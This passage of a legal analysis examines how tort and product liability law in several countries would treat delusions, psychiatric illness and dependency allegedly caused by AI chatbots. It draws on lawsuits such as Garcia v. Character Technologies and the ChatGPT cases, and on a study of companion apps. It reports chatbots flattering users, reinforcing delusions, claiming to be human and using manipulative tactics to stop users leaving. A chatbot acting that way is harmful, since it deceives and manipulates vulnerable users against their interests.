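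By contrast, the High Court of Australia had already refused, in *Tame v New South Wales* (2002), to make either a sudden shock or direct perception an absolute requirement. In one of the two cases it decided together, a couple's 16-year-old son died in the desert after his employer left him alone on the remote cattle station where he worked. The parents heard by telephone that he was missing, and learned months later that he was dead. They won, partly because the employer had assured the mother that the boy would be supervised.

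After a road accident, a police officer mistakenly recorded the other driver's blood alcohol reading as Mrs Tame's. The police corrected the form and apologised, but she became preoccupied with the error and developed a psychotic depression. She lost her case because the judges held that the officer could not reasonably have foreseen such a reaction to a clerical mistake. Under statutes in most states, the test is now whether the defendant should have foreseen that a person of "normal fortitude" might develop a psychiatric illness. The New South Wales statute makes an exception if the defendant knew, or should have known, that the claimant had less than normal fortitude.

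American courts have used several tests for these claims, and the test still varies by state. The oldest required a physical impact. Many courts then extended recovery to people in the "zone of danger", meaning those whom the defendant's carelessness could have physically injured. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), a driver killed a girl in front of her mother and sister. The sister may have been close enough to the car to claim under that rule, but the mother was a few yards too far away. The California Supreme Court thought this distinction absurd and allowed the mother's claim too. It told judges to consider how near the claimant was to the accident, whether she saw it and how closely she was related to the victim.

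Lower courts applied these factors so loosely that the same court turned them into fixed conditions in *Thing v La Chusa* (1989). Maria Thing was nearby when a car hit her son, but she did not see or hear it. She ran to the road, found him bloody and unconscious, and thought he was dead. Her claim failed because she was not present and aware of the injury when it happened. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* now covers bystanders in section 48, which requires a close relative who perceives a serious bodily injury as it occurs. Section 47 covers people whom the defendant harms directly. It requires either that the defendant put them in danger of immediate bodily harm or that the carelessness occurred in one of a few kinds of activity or relationship that are especially likely to cause serious emotional harm.

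### Weeks of conversation

Apart from the last part of section 47 and the Australian rule, these tests make sense only if there was an accident. They depend on where the claimant stood, what the claimant saw and when. The deluded user was at home for weeks, in no physical danger, reading mostly friendly messages.

English judges have struggled before with harm that develops gradually. In *North Glamorgan NHS Trust v Walters* (2002), they treated the 36 hours from a baby's seizure to his death as one horrifying event, and his mother won damages. In *Sion v Hampstead Health Authority* (1994), a father who had watched his son decline in hospital for 14 days lost because he had suffered no sudden shock. The majority in *Paul* found this line of cases unworkable, overruled *Walters* and abandoned the requirement that a secondary victim suffer a sudden shock. A conversation with an AI companion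 would be even harder to treat as one event, because the user can always resume it the next day. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this absence of natural endpoints among the features of AI companions that could harm people.

The user's best answer is that the rules about presence and perception should not matter here, because they exist for people who suffer when something happens to someone else, and nothing happened to anyone else. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Paul* strongly supports this answer. The majority denied that English law specially restricts claims for psychiatric harm, apart from requiring a recognised illness. In their view, bystanders lose because the law does not generally compensate people for the effects of another person's death or injury, whether those effects are mental, physical or financial.

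A 39 Essex Chambers talk on *Paul* (2024) lists a separate category for claimants whose own psychiatric injury was foreseeable although physical injury was not. The clearest examples involve stress at work. In *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1995), a social work manager had a breakdown from overwork. He returned on the understanding that he would have help, but the council soon withdrew it and he broke down again. Although there was no accident and nobody was in danger, the judge held the council liable for the second breakdown, which it should have foreseen after the first. In another English case from the 1990s, a hospital wrongly told a mother that her baby had died, and she recovered damages for her illness. The hospital accepted that it owed her a duty of care, so the judge did not have to decide whether careless words alone could create one.

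Employers owe their staff a duty of care, but no English court has decided whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty to protect their mental health. The company knows which account it is dealing with and can monitor the conversation, so the relationship is fairly close. The case for a duty is stronger if the company sells the chatbot for emotional support. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis that the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned from the law firm AWO. The analysis found no effective legal route to compensation in any of its four scenarios, one of which involves a wellbeing assistant that seems sympathetic but misses signs that a user is getting worse. Smakman attributes this partly to the lack of a settled standard of care for such products, and considers emotional harm a poor fit with existing rules.

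*Page v Smith* is unlikely to help a user who merely ran a risk of self-harm. Under *Page*, a claimant who can show that physical injury was foreseeable does not have to show that psychiatric illness was foreseeable too. A user might meet that test if the company should have foreseen that confirming delusions could lead some users to hurt themselves. But in a 2007 case about workers who had inhaled asbestos, the House of Lords refused to apply *Page* to a man who became depressed because he feared a future disease. The judges thought that *Page* applied to immediate accidents.

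### The vegetarians' claim

American law provides the best reply to the argument that a user is a direct victim, in *Urgesh Gupta v. Asha Enterprises L.L.C* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2011). Sixteen Hindu customers told a restaurant that their samosas were for strict vegetarians, and staff assured them that it did not make samosas with meat. After eating some, the customers became suspicious and telephoned, but staff reassured them again, so they went on eating. The restaurant had swapped their tray with another customer's, and their samosas contained meat. The customers believed that eating meat had harmed their souls and that they had to travel to the Ganges for a purification ceremony.

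The customers who were given the wrong samosas were direct victims, but New Jersey courts allowed independent claims for negligently caused distress in only two situations. Either the defendant's carelessness put claimants in reasonable fear of immediate injury to themselves, or the claimants saw a close relative die or suffer serious injury. The customers' claim fitted neither situation, and the judges added that the group had offered no evidence of sufficiently serious harm.

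The deluded user, like these customers, asked about a possible mistake and carried on because the answer was reassuring. If a restaurant owes nothing for the distress of customers whom its staff misinformed three times, a company could argue that it owes nothing for distress caused by a chatbot. The rule is also sensible, because businesses disappoint people every day, and a general duty to avoid upsetting customers would turn lost luggage and ruined wedding cakes into personal injury claims.

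However, that reason is much weaker when the customer becomes psychotic. The user's claim could also fit section 47 better than the vegetarians' did. Courts have long allowed distress claims against telegraph companies that wrongly announced a death, because such a message is especially likely to cause serious distress. A companion chatbot that users consult about their fears and relationships is arguably closer to a telegraph company than to a restaurant, though a chatbot used mostly for writing code is not. In *Molien v Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a man to sue after a doctor misdiagnosed his wife with syphilis and told her to have him tested. California judges later based such claims on a duty the defendant had assumed towards the claimant or that arose from their relationship. Tennessee treats mental injury much like any other negligence claim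 if the injury is severe and expert evidence supports it.

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to emotional injury if the model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer, the same condition as for financial loss. A chatbot that threatened or sexually groomed someone would meet that condition. It is less clear whether a chatbot that agreed too readily with a deluded user would, since people who flatter a friend's bad ideas are not usually serious wrongdoers. But a therapist who flattered a patient's bad ideas for weeks might well be negligent.

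The court in *Gupta* also revived the customers' claim that the restaurant had broken an express warranty, which is a seller's promise about the goods. It held that damages for this could include emotional distress, and also the cost of the trip to India if the restaurant should have foreseen it when it made the sale. A user whose subscription came with a specific promise about mental safety could try the same argument. The company would reply that its terms exclude warranties and that a chatbot subscription is a service, so these rules on the sale of goods may not apply.

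### Could the company have foreseen an illness?

Outside the United States, a claim by a user with a diagnosed psychiatric illness may depend on whether the company should have foreseen that kind of illness. The clinical evidence so far consists largely of individual cases and early surveys. In late 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the case cannot show that the chatbot caused her delusion.

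The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because clinicians do not always ask about chatbot use or record it. It could also be lower, because becoming psychotic may lead people to talk to chatbots more.

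OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI counted signs in messages, not diagnoses. But if one in a hundred could attribute their illness to the chatbot, a single week's users would include 5,600 potential claimants, which lends some support to Lord Wilberforce's worry about disproportionate liability.

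Lawsuits against AI companies are a less reliable source than case histories, because lawyers draft the complaints. This is true even when psychiatrists discuss the alleged harms, as Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) do in *Psychiatric Times*. Allen Frances, who led the work on an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual, calls litigation "our only hope" of making the industry more responsible.

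This evidence is probably enough to show that a large developer should now foresee some risk to users who are already ill or close to it. It is weaker evidence of risk to people of ordinary resilience, who matter most under the Canadian and Australian rules. Mr Mustapha, for example, recovered nothing, although the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the bottling company owed him a duty, that it had been careless and that he was seriously ill. He lost because he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude would have become ill after seeing a fly in a bottle.

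Several weeks of false confirmation from an apparent expert is a much more plausible cause of illness than a fly. A user may also have told the chatbot about a previous breakdown or four days without sleep. A company that scans conversations for such signs, as OpenAI did to produce its estimate, would find it hard to argue that it could not have known. The user still has to prove that they would not have become ill without the chatbot. CEPA's *Sue the Chatbot* discusses a similar claim by an imaginary user called Alex. It notes that English negligence law has no special rules to help Alex prove causation, although judges could order the company to share technical information.

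In the table, we assume that the deluded user can prove carelessness and causation. "Illness" means a condition that a psychiatrist would recognise as an illness, even if no one diagnosed it at the time.

| System | With an illness | Without an illness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually no: no physical danger or special relationship | Usually no, for the same reason |
| England | Possibly, if a court accepts a duty of care | No |
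| Canada | Possibly, if an ordinary person could have fallen ill | Possibly, if the harm was serious and prolonged |
| Australia | Possibly, on much the same condition, or if the company should have known of a vulnerability | No |
| Germany | Possibly, as a careless injury to health | No |
| France | Possibly | Possibly, as moral harm |

In England, a claim for lost wages also requires an illness, so whether someone can recover a year's lost salary could depend on whether their false belief was a delusion or a stubborn mistake.

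### A parent who reads the logs

Suppose the deluded user's mother lives in another city. After her child is admitted to hospital with psychosis, she reads several hundred pages of the conversation and develops a depressive illness.

In England she has almost no chance. Tara Purchase, whose claim failed alongside *Paul*, came home to find her 20-year-old daughter dead. She then discovered a voice message, nearly five minutes long, that had recorded her daughter's dying breaths. The call had ended about five minutes before she arrived. Reading a log in another city some days later is further removed from the death, so it will not be enough either.

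California courts would reject the claim too, because the mother was not present when the injury happened. Section 48 of the *Restatement* also requires a serious bodily injury to the relative. The outcome in Canada is harder to predict, because *Saadati* settled how serious mental harm must be, but the claimant in that case had been in the accident himself.

The mother would do better in New South Wales, where a close relative does not have to witness anything, although the company must have killed or injured the victim or put them in peril. The user's psychosis arguably counts as an injury. In Germany she could rely on the 2022 judgment, in which the father had not witnessed the abuse either, but she and her child would both need to have suffered an injury to health. French courts allow close relatives of a seriously injured person to claim for their own distress, so the mother might be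 able to claim there without being ill herself.

Suppose she had written to the company a month earlier, with extracts from the conversation, and asked it to intervene. Her letter would greatly help her child's claim, because it would show that the company knew about the risk. In England it would probably not help her own claim, because she still would not have witnessed an accident.

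## Product liability and the chatbot lawsuits

A company sued by the deluded user might reply that it tested its chatbot as carefully as anyone could have. That would be a complete defence to negligence. It may not be one if the chatbot is a product, because a company can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability, and the people suing OpenAI in California rely on it heavily.

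### Liability without carelessness

The American rule comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which most states have adopted in some form. A business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the physical harm the product causes, however careful the business was. Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A single kettle that leaves the factory with loose wiring has a manufacturing defect. If the handle of every kettle gets hot enough to burn a hand, the design is defective. If the kettle is safe only when half full, the maker must tell buyers or be liable for failure to warn.

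Chatbot claimants mostly allege defective design and failure to warn, since everyone who uses a particular version gets the same model. In California, a claimant can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other, under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), is to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test would suit a user who fell ill from lack of sleep because a companion chatbot answered every goodnight with another question. The company would have to show that these questions had a benefit other than longer conversations.

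A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the company knew or could have known about and that users would not expect. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, but this probably doesn't help the company much against a claim like the deluded user's, because the notice warns about wrong answers and not about losing touch with reality.

Under strict liability, claimants also do not have to show that the company had a special relationship with them. In California, they can use more evidence too. A claimant cannot prove negligence by showing that the company added a safeguard after an accident, but the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence of a design defect in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974). AI companies change their models often, so claimants will have many changes to cite. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering version of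 its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it.

These advantages are smaller in states where the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, because asking whether a safer design was practical is close to asking whether a careful company would have used it. Claimants therefore usually sue for negligence as well.

Calling a chatbot a product does not widen the kinds of harm that count. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and their property. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not use product liability to recover repair costs or lost income. The investor could likewise prove that the chatbot's flattery was a design defect and still not recover the $30,000. Claims for mental harm without physical injury also face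 much the same limits as in negligence. Strict liability mainly helps people who have suffered a recognised kind of damage but cannot prove that anyone was careless.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

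Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023, when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He grew withdrawn, left the school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with that character.

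His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders before and after they ran the company, and had licensed the company's model. She alleged product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and violations of a Florida statute on deceptive trade practices.

The company argued that it provided a service, not a product. Conway noted that section 402A's examples of products are all tangible, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and that courts generally refuse to treat ideas as products. One court had refused when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. But a Florida judge had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the victim's complaint was that the app distracted drivers, not that it contained a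 harmful idea. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Many characters also insisted they were real people.

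Conway's distinction is easy to apply to the missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character writes. It is much harder to apply to a character that says it is human, because the statement expresses an idea but the company may have trained the model to make it. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". The same could be said of nearly anything a chatbot writes, so this reasoning helps claimants but leaves very little that the distinction would exclude from product liability.

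Conway also allowed the negligence claim to proceed. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app. Conway did not find a duty based on custody, because the company had never had custody of Sewell. She was not prepared, at this stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech that the First Amendment might protect.

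The judge dismissed only the distress claim outright. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough for this tort, and the chatbot's conduct all took place on a screen. Garcia was also suing over her own distress, although the conduct was directed at her son and she was not present. If other Florida judges also require physical contact, this tort will hardly ever apply to chatbots there, even when the conversation is very cruel.

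Losing that claim probably made little difference to Garcia, because Florida's wrongful death statute lets parents recover damages for their own mental pain when a child dies. If Sewell had survived, she would have found it much harder to claim damages for the same distress.

The court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties announced a settlement in January 2026. As a result, no appeals court has reviewed Conway's ruling, and no jury has decided whether the app was defective.

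### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases against OpenAI from four California counties into one proceeding, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (JCCP 5431). One judge manages the preparation of all the cases, so the same engineers, for instance, do not have to give evidence twelve times. By 1 December, the proceeding included 33 cases and was before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

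When lawyers for most of the claimants asked Murphy to combine the first eight cases, they said all eight concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. In each case they blamed human-like mannerisms, a memory that stored intimate details, a tendency to affirm the user's emotions, pressure to keep the conversation going and availability at any hour. The table sorts some of the cases by the harm alleged and names the person who suffered it. The Habib case and those in the last group come from a batch of lawsuits filed in October 2026, except for Brooks, which was one of the original eight.

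| Harm alleged | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Death of a user | Adam Raine (16), Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti (48), Mathias Habib (15) |
| Death of someone else | Suzanne Adams (83) |
| Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Hannah Madden (32), Jacob Irwin (30) |
| Delusions or psychosis without physical injury | Allan Brooks (48), Mariah Hill, Garrett Works |

When someone has died, the company cannot deny that the law recognises this kind of damage, but the law still does not compensate all of it. In California, for example, relatives can claim for the loss of the dead person's love, companionship and financial support, but not for their own grief.

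Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). The claim can succeed even if she never used ChatGPT, because California has allowed injured bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969. A second lawsuit over the same deaths is under way in federal court, where a judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit overlapped too much with the state case (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

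Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of providing a defective product and failing to report the attacker to the authorities after flagging her account. In a Florida case about a 2025 university shooting, OpenAI denies that it could have known what the gunman planned or that it had a duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

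Other claimants allege physical harm from bad advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical guidance led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose allege that the chatbot acted as a "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)).

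The damage in these two cases is as conventional as the lung injury in the cleaning-products example, but the alleged defect lies largely in the information, which courts have been least willing to treat as a product. People who complain of flattery and dependency can point more easily to a design choice, but they have more trouble showing that the law recognizes their harm.

The purest example is Allan Brooks, whose story closely resembles the deluded user's. Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, has told journalists that over three weeks in 2025 ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. His lawyers told Murphy that all eight cases involved "serious physical and mental health injuries", but the only harm they listed for Brooks was an "AI-related delusional disorder". Hill wanted to communicate with someone close to her who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source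 of information. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, months of manipulation by ChatGPT made both psychotic, and both are now recovering.

Even if Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, these three will still need to persuade him that a psychotic illness is physical harm, or that California's rules on mental harm cover them for some other reason, such as a duty that OpenAI had assumed. They have a respectable argument that it is physical harm, because psychosis can put someone in hospital, and in *Molien* the California Supreme Court doubted that judges could sensibly separate physical injuries from psychological ones.

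None of these people is suing mainly over lost money or a changed belief, but such harms appear in complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states emphasise physical danger and risks to children, but also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The states rely mainly on laws against misleading consumers, so they do not have to fit each harm into a tort.

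### Product or service?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in San Francisco, according to National Law Review. Judges in California have disagreed about similar software. In 2023, Judge Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge considered their features individually and accepted that some could be. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a judge in San Diego ruled tentatively that alleging Uber's app was a product was enough to begin a product liability case. She added that a trial court's written ruling has no value as precedent, which also applies to Kuhl's.

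Losing the argument that chatbots are products would hurt the claimants less than the name of the proceeding suggests. After rejecting the product claims of social media users, Kuhl allowed them to continue in negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The woman who brought that case complained chiefly of harm to her mental health. The verdict did not require a finding that Instagram was a product. The companies said they would appeal.

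Proving that a chatbot's design is defective may be harder than proving that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review quotes a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that a video game character says a line because a person programmed it, whereas nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces particular words. A company could argue that no particular design choice produced a harmful sentence, and therefore that no alternative design would have prevented it.

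Cristina Frattone and Federico Ruggeri offer a good reply in Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025). They argue that ChatGPT could already block conversations that might infringe copyright, so OpenAI could have designed it to stop conversations about suicide too. They also point out that OpenAI's logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide in Adam Raine's conversations. The reply works less well for Brooks, because a filter would have had to distinguish his delusion about mathematics from an amateur's honest mistake or someone's plans for a novel. Brooks might do better to argue that OpenAI should have trained the model to agree less.

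In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, manipulated Jonathan into delusions and violent planning before his death (AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*). In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that although the complaint discusses Gemini's design, the claims are really about what the chatbot wrote (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)).

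Google's argument uses Conway's distinction against the claimant. If judges accept Google's version, claims about sycophancy will be the most vulnerable, because sycophancy is visible only in a model's answers. Claims about missing age checks or the failure to alert a parent should survive.

By early December 2026, there were no reports that Google's motion had been decided or that Schulman had ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. Plaintiffs are still filing new claims. On 4 November a 13-year-old girl who had come across Gemini on a school laptop sued Google, alleging that the chatbot had diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her self-harm from her family (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026)). Her lawyers allege negligence and infliction of emotional distress as well as defective design and failure to warn, so the case does not depend on whether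 Gemini is a product.

### The new European directive

The European Union's Directive (EU) 2024/2853 defines software as a product, and its recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, include software that people use over the internet. OpenAI's argument about services would therefore be much weaker there. A company can be liable even if it gives the software away, as long as it does so in the course of business.

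The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, people there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. A chatbot already on the market by that date generally stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But under the directive's recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a company that puts a very different model into an existing app may bring the app under the new rules.

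Article 6 lists the damage that can found a claim:

- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use for professional purposes

Someone who has suffered one of these harms can also claim the resulting financial losses, and compensation for pain or distress if national law provides it. Under the recitals, pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy should not trigger liability by themselves. The recitals describe psychological damage as affecting a person's general state of health and potentially requiring treatment.

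The directive makes the biggest difference to a deluded user who is ill. A German user with a delusional disorder could claim for the illness and lost wages without proving that anyone was careless, but a user who was only stubbornly mistaken could claim for neither. The investor gains nothing, since the chatbot harmed no one's health and destroyed no property, and neither does the companion user without a diagnosis. In France, people in their position would still have to rely on the general fault rule.

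Even a user who is ill may have trouble getting compensation under EU product liability law, because it may not cover what a chatbot writes. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper advised people with rheumatic pain to apply horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the newspaper was a product but the advice in it was not. The recitals of the new Product Liability Directive also exclude information. Frattone and Ruggeri think it is uncertain whether this exempts a chatbot's answers, because a court could treat them either as a separate information service or as a core function of the software.

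Treating a chatbot's answers as a core function seems more natural, because producing answers is the main thing a chatbot does, while one wrong column does not make a newspaper worse as a newspaper. Still, a judge might find it odd that bad advice about horseradish leads to strict liability when it comes from a chatbot but not from a columnist. European judges could draw a line much like Conway's, with strict liability for a chatbot that draws people into delusions but not for one that gets a medical fact wrong.

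### Britain and India

The new directive does not apply in Britain, where strict liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act covers goods and electricity, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that most stand-alone software is neither. A talking toy with a chatbot inside it does count as goods. If the toy made a child mentally ill, the child could probably claim without proving negligence, because the Act's definition of personal injury includes impairment of a person's mental condition. A child who became ill after talking to the same chatbot on a website would have to prove negligence.

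The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing these rules. If it recommends including software, and Parliament agrees, English users with a psychiatric illness would no longer have to prove fault. The investor would also need Parliament to widen the Act's definition of damage, which covers only death, personal injury and damage to property.

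India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 goes further than California law by applying product liability to services as well as goods, so a company would gain little by calling its chatbot a service. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) think the Act's definitions are wide enough to cover AI models and applications built on them. Developers could count as manufacturers, and companies that offer chatbots to the public could count as service providers.

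The Act covers fewer kinds of harm than this suggests. It applies to personal injury, illness, death and damage to property other than the product itself. It covers mental agony or emotional distress only when they accompany an injury, an illness or property damage, and its product liability rules expressly exclude commercial or economic loss. An Indian user who became psychotic could argue that the psychosis was an illness. Neither the investor nor a user who was badly distressed but not ill could use these rules.

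The Act also excludes free services. Kumar and colleagues note that this may rule out claims about free AI applications. If two people received the same harmful answers from the same chatbot and became equally ill, perhaps only the one who paid for a subscription could claim.

Product liability under the Act excludes economic loss, so a customer misled about a refund, as Jake Moffatt was about his fare, would have to bring an ordinary consumer complaint about the service under a different part of the Act. Kumar and colleagues class a chatbot's false information about a refund policy as a possible "deficiency" in the service, which can include negligence that causes loss. They found no consumer cases about AI in the Indian courts, and suggest that consumers may not know their rights and that the agencies responsible may lack technical expertise.

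## Dependency on a chatbot without a diagnosed illness

These product liability rules do not help the companion user, who has lost friends and a course of study by talking to a chatbot for five hours a day but has no diagnosed illness. Lawyers have no settled name for this harm, and in most countries no tort covers it.

### What dependency is

Dependency means heavy reliance on a chatbot that displaces other people or activities, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed an illness. Heavy use alone is not dependency, since a translator may work with a chatbot for eight hours a day and still see friends every evening. Attachment is an emotional bond, and someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a night can be attached to it without giving anything up. Addiction, in the clinical sense, means losing control over a habit and continuing despite serious harm. Psychiatrists diagnose gambling disorder,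 and the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists an addiction to chatbots.

A dependent user may lose time, money, friendships, skills and the ability to stop. The companion user spends about 1,800 hours a year with the chatbot, roughly as many as in a full-time job, but may spend only $240 a year if the subscription is $20 a month. The skills at risk are mostly social. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, warns that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot may become worse at handling conflict with other people.

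Measuring these losses requires knowing what the user would otherwise have done. Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Someone who gave up evenings alone in front of the television for a chatbot has lost much less than someone who gave up singing in a choir.

### What the studies show

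The clearest experiment on the ability to stop is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying it was leaving, 200 times for each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

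The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay in the experiment |
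|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that it will suffer if the user goes | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to demand an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user has yet to hear | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Writes as though the user needs its permission to leave | 13% | 63 seconds |
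| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | No test |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

Because the experiment assigned the farewells at random, it is good evidence that the wording caused people to stay. People who received the hint stayed out of curiosity, while some of the other tactics made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

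However, the experiment does not measure dependency. If the most effective tactic worked once a day for a year, it would take up a total of about eight hours of a user's time. The companion user spends that long on the chatbot in less than two days.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to measuring dependency in a 2025 trial. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social by the end. But the participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how they would have fared without one. Participants also used the chatbot for little more than five minutes a day on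 average.

In a 2026 experiment that JCOTS describes, researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different groups and had them talk to chatbots. Those whose chatbots agreed with them uncritically later found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. This is some evidence that sycophancy can make human company less attractive, but not that it makes people lose their friends.

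Another 2026 study analysed over 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. The researchers found constant flattery, claims of sentience and escalating, addictive use. Because they chose people who already reported harm, we cannot tell from the study how common such harm is, or whether these people would have been well without a chatbot.

JCOTS concludes that there is little evidence yet of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm. It also reports that small, short studies have found less loneliness, depression and anxiety among chatbot users. But a claimant only has to prove causation in their own case. If friends testify that the claimant cancelled on them week after week, and the chat logs include messages pleading with the claimant to stay in, a judge could find that the chatbot caused the harm in that case.

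### Putting a price on the losses

Suppose that the companion user can prove carelessness and causation. The claim still has to fit a kind of damage that the law accepts.

England, Australia and Germany do not compensate mental harm without an illness. The Canadian test is more promising because it requires only serious and prolonged harm, but a user who is fairly content with spending five hours a day on the chatbot will struggle to meet it. The subscription and the wasted course fees are pure economic loss. The company can also argue that it provided the conversations the user paid for.

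Courts can award damages for time spent in unlawful detention. In *Thompson v Commissioner of Police* (1997), the English Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour. At that rate, one evening with the chatbot would justify substantial damages. But the tort of false imprisonment requires complete confinement, and the user could have closed the app at any time, even if the chatbot was writing that it had grabbed the user's arm.

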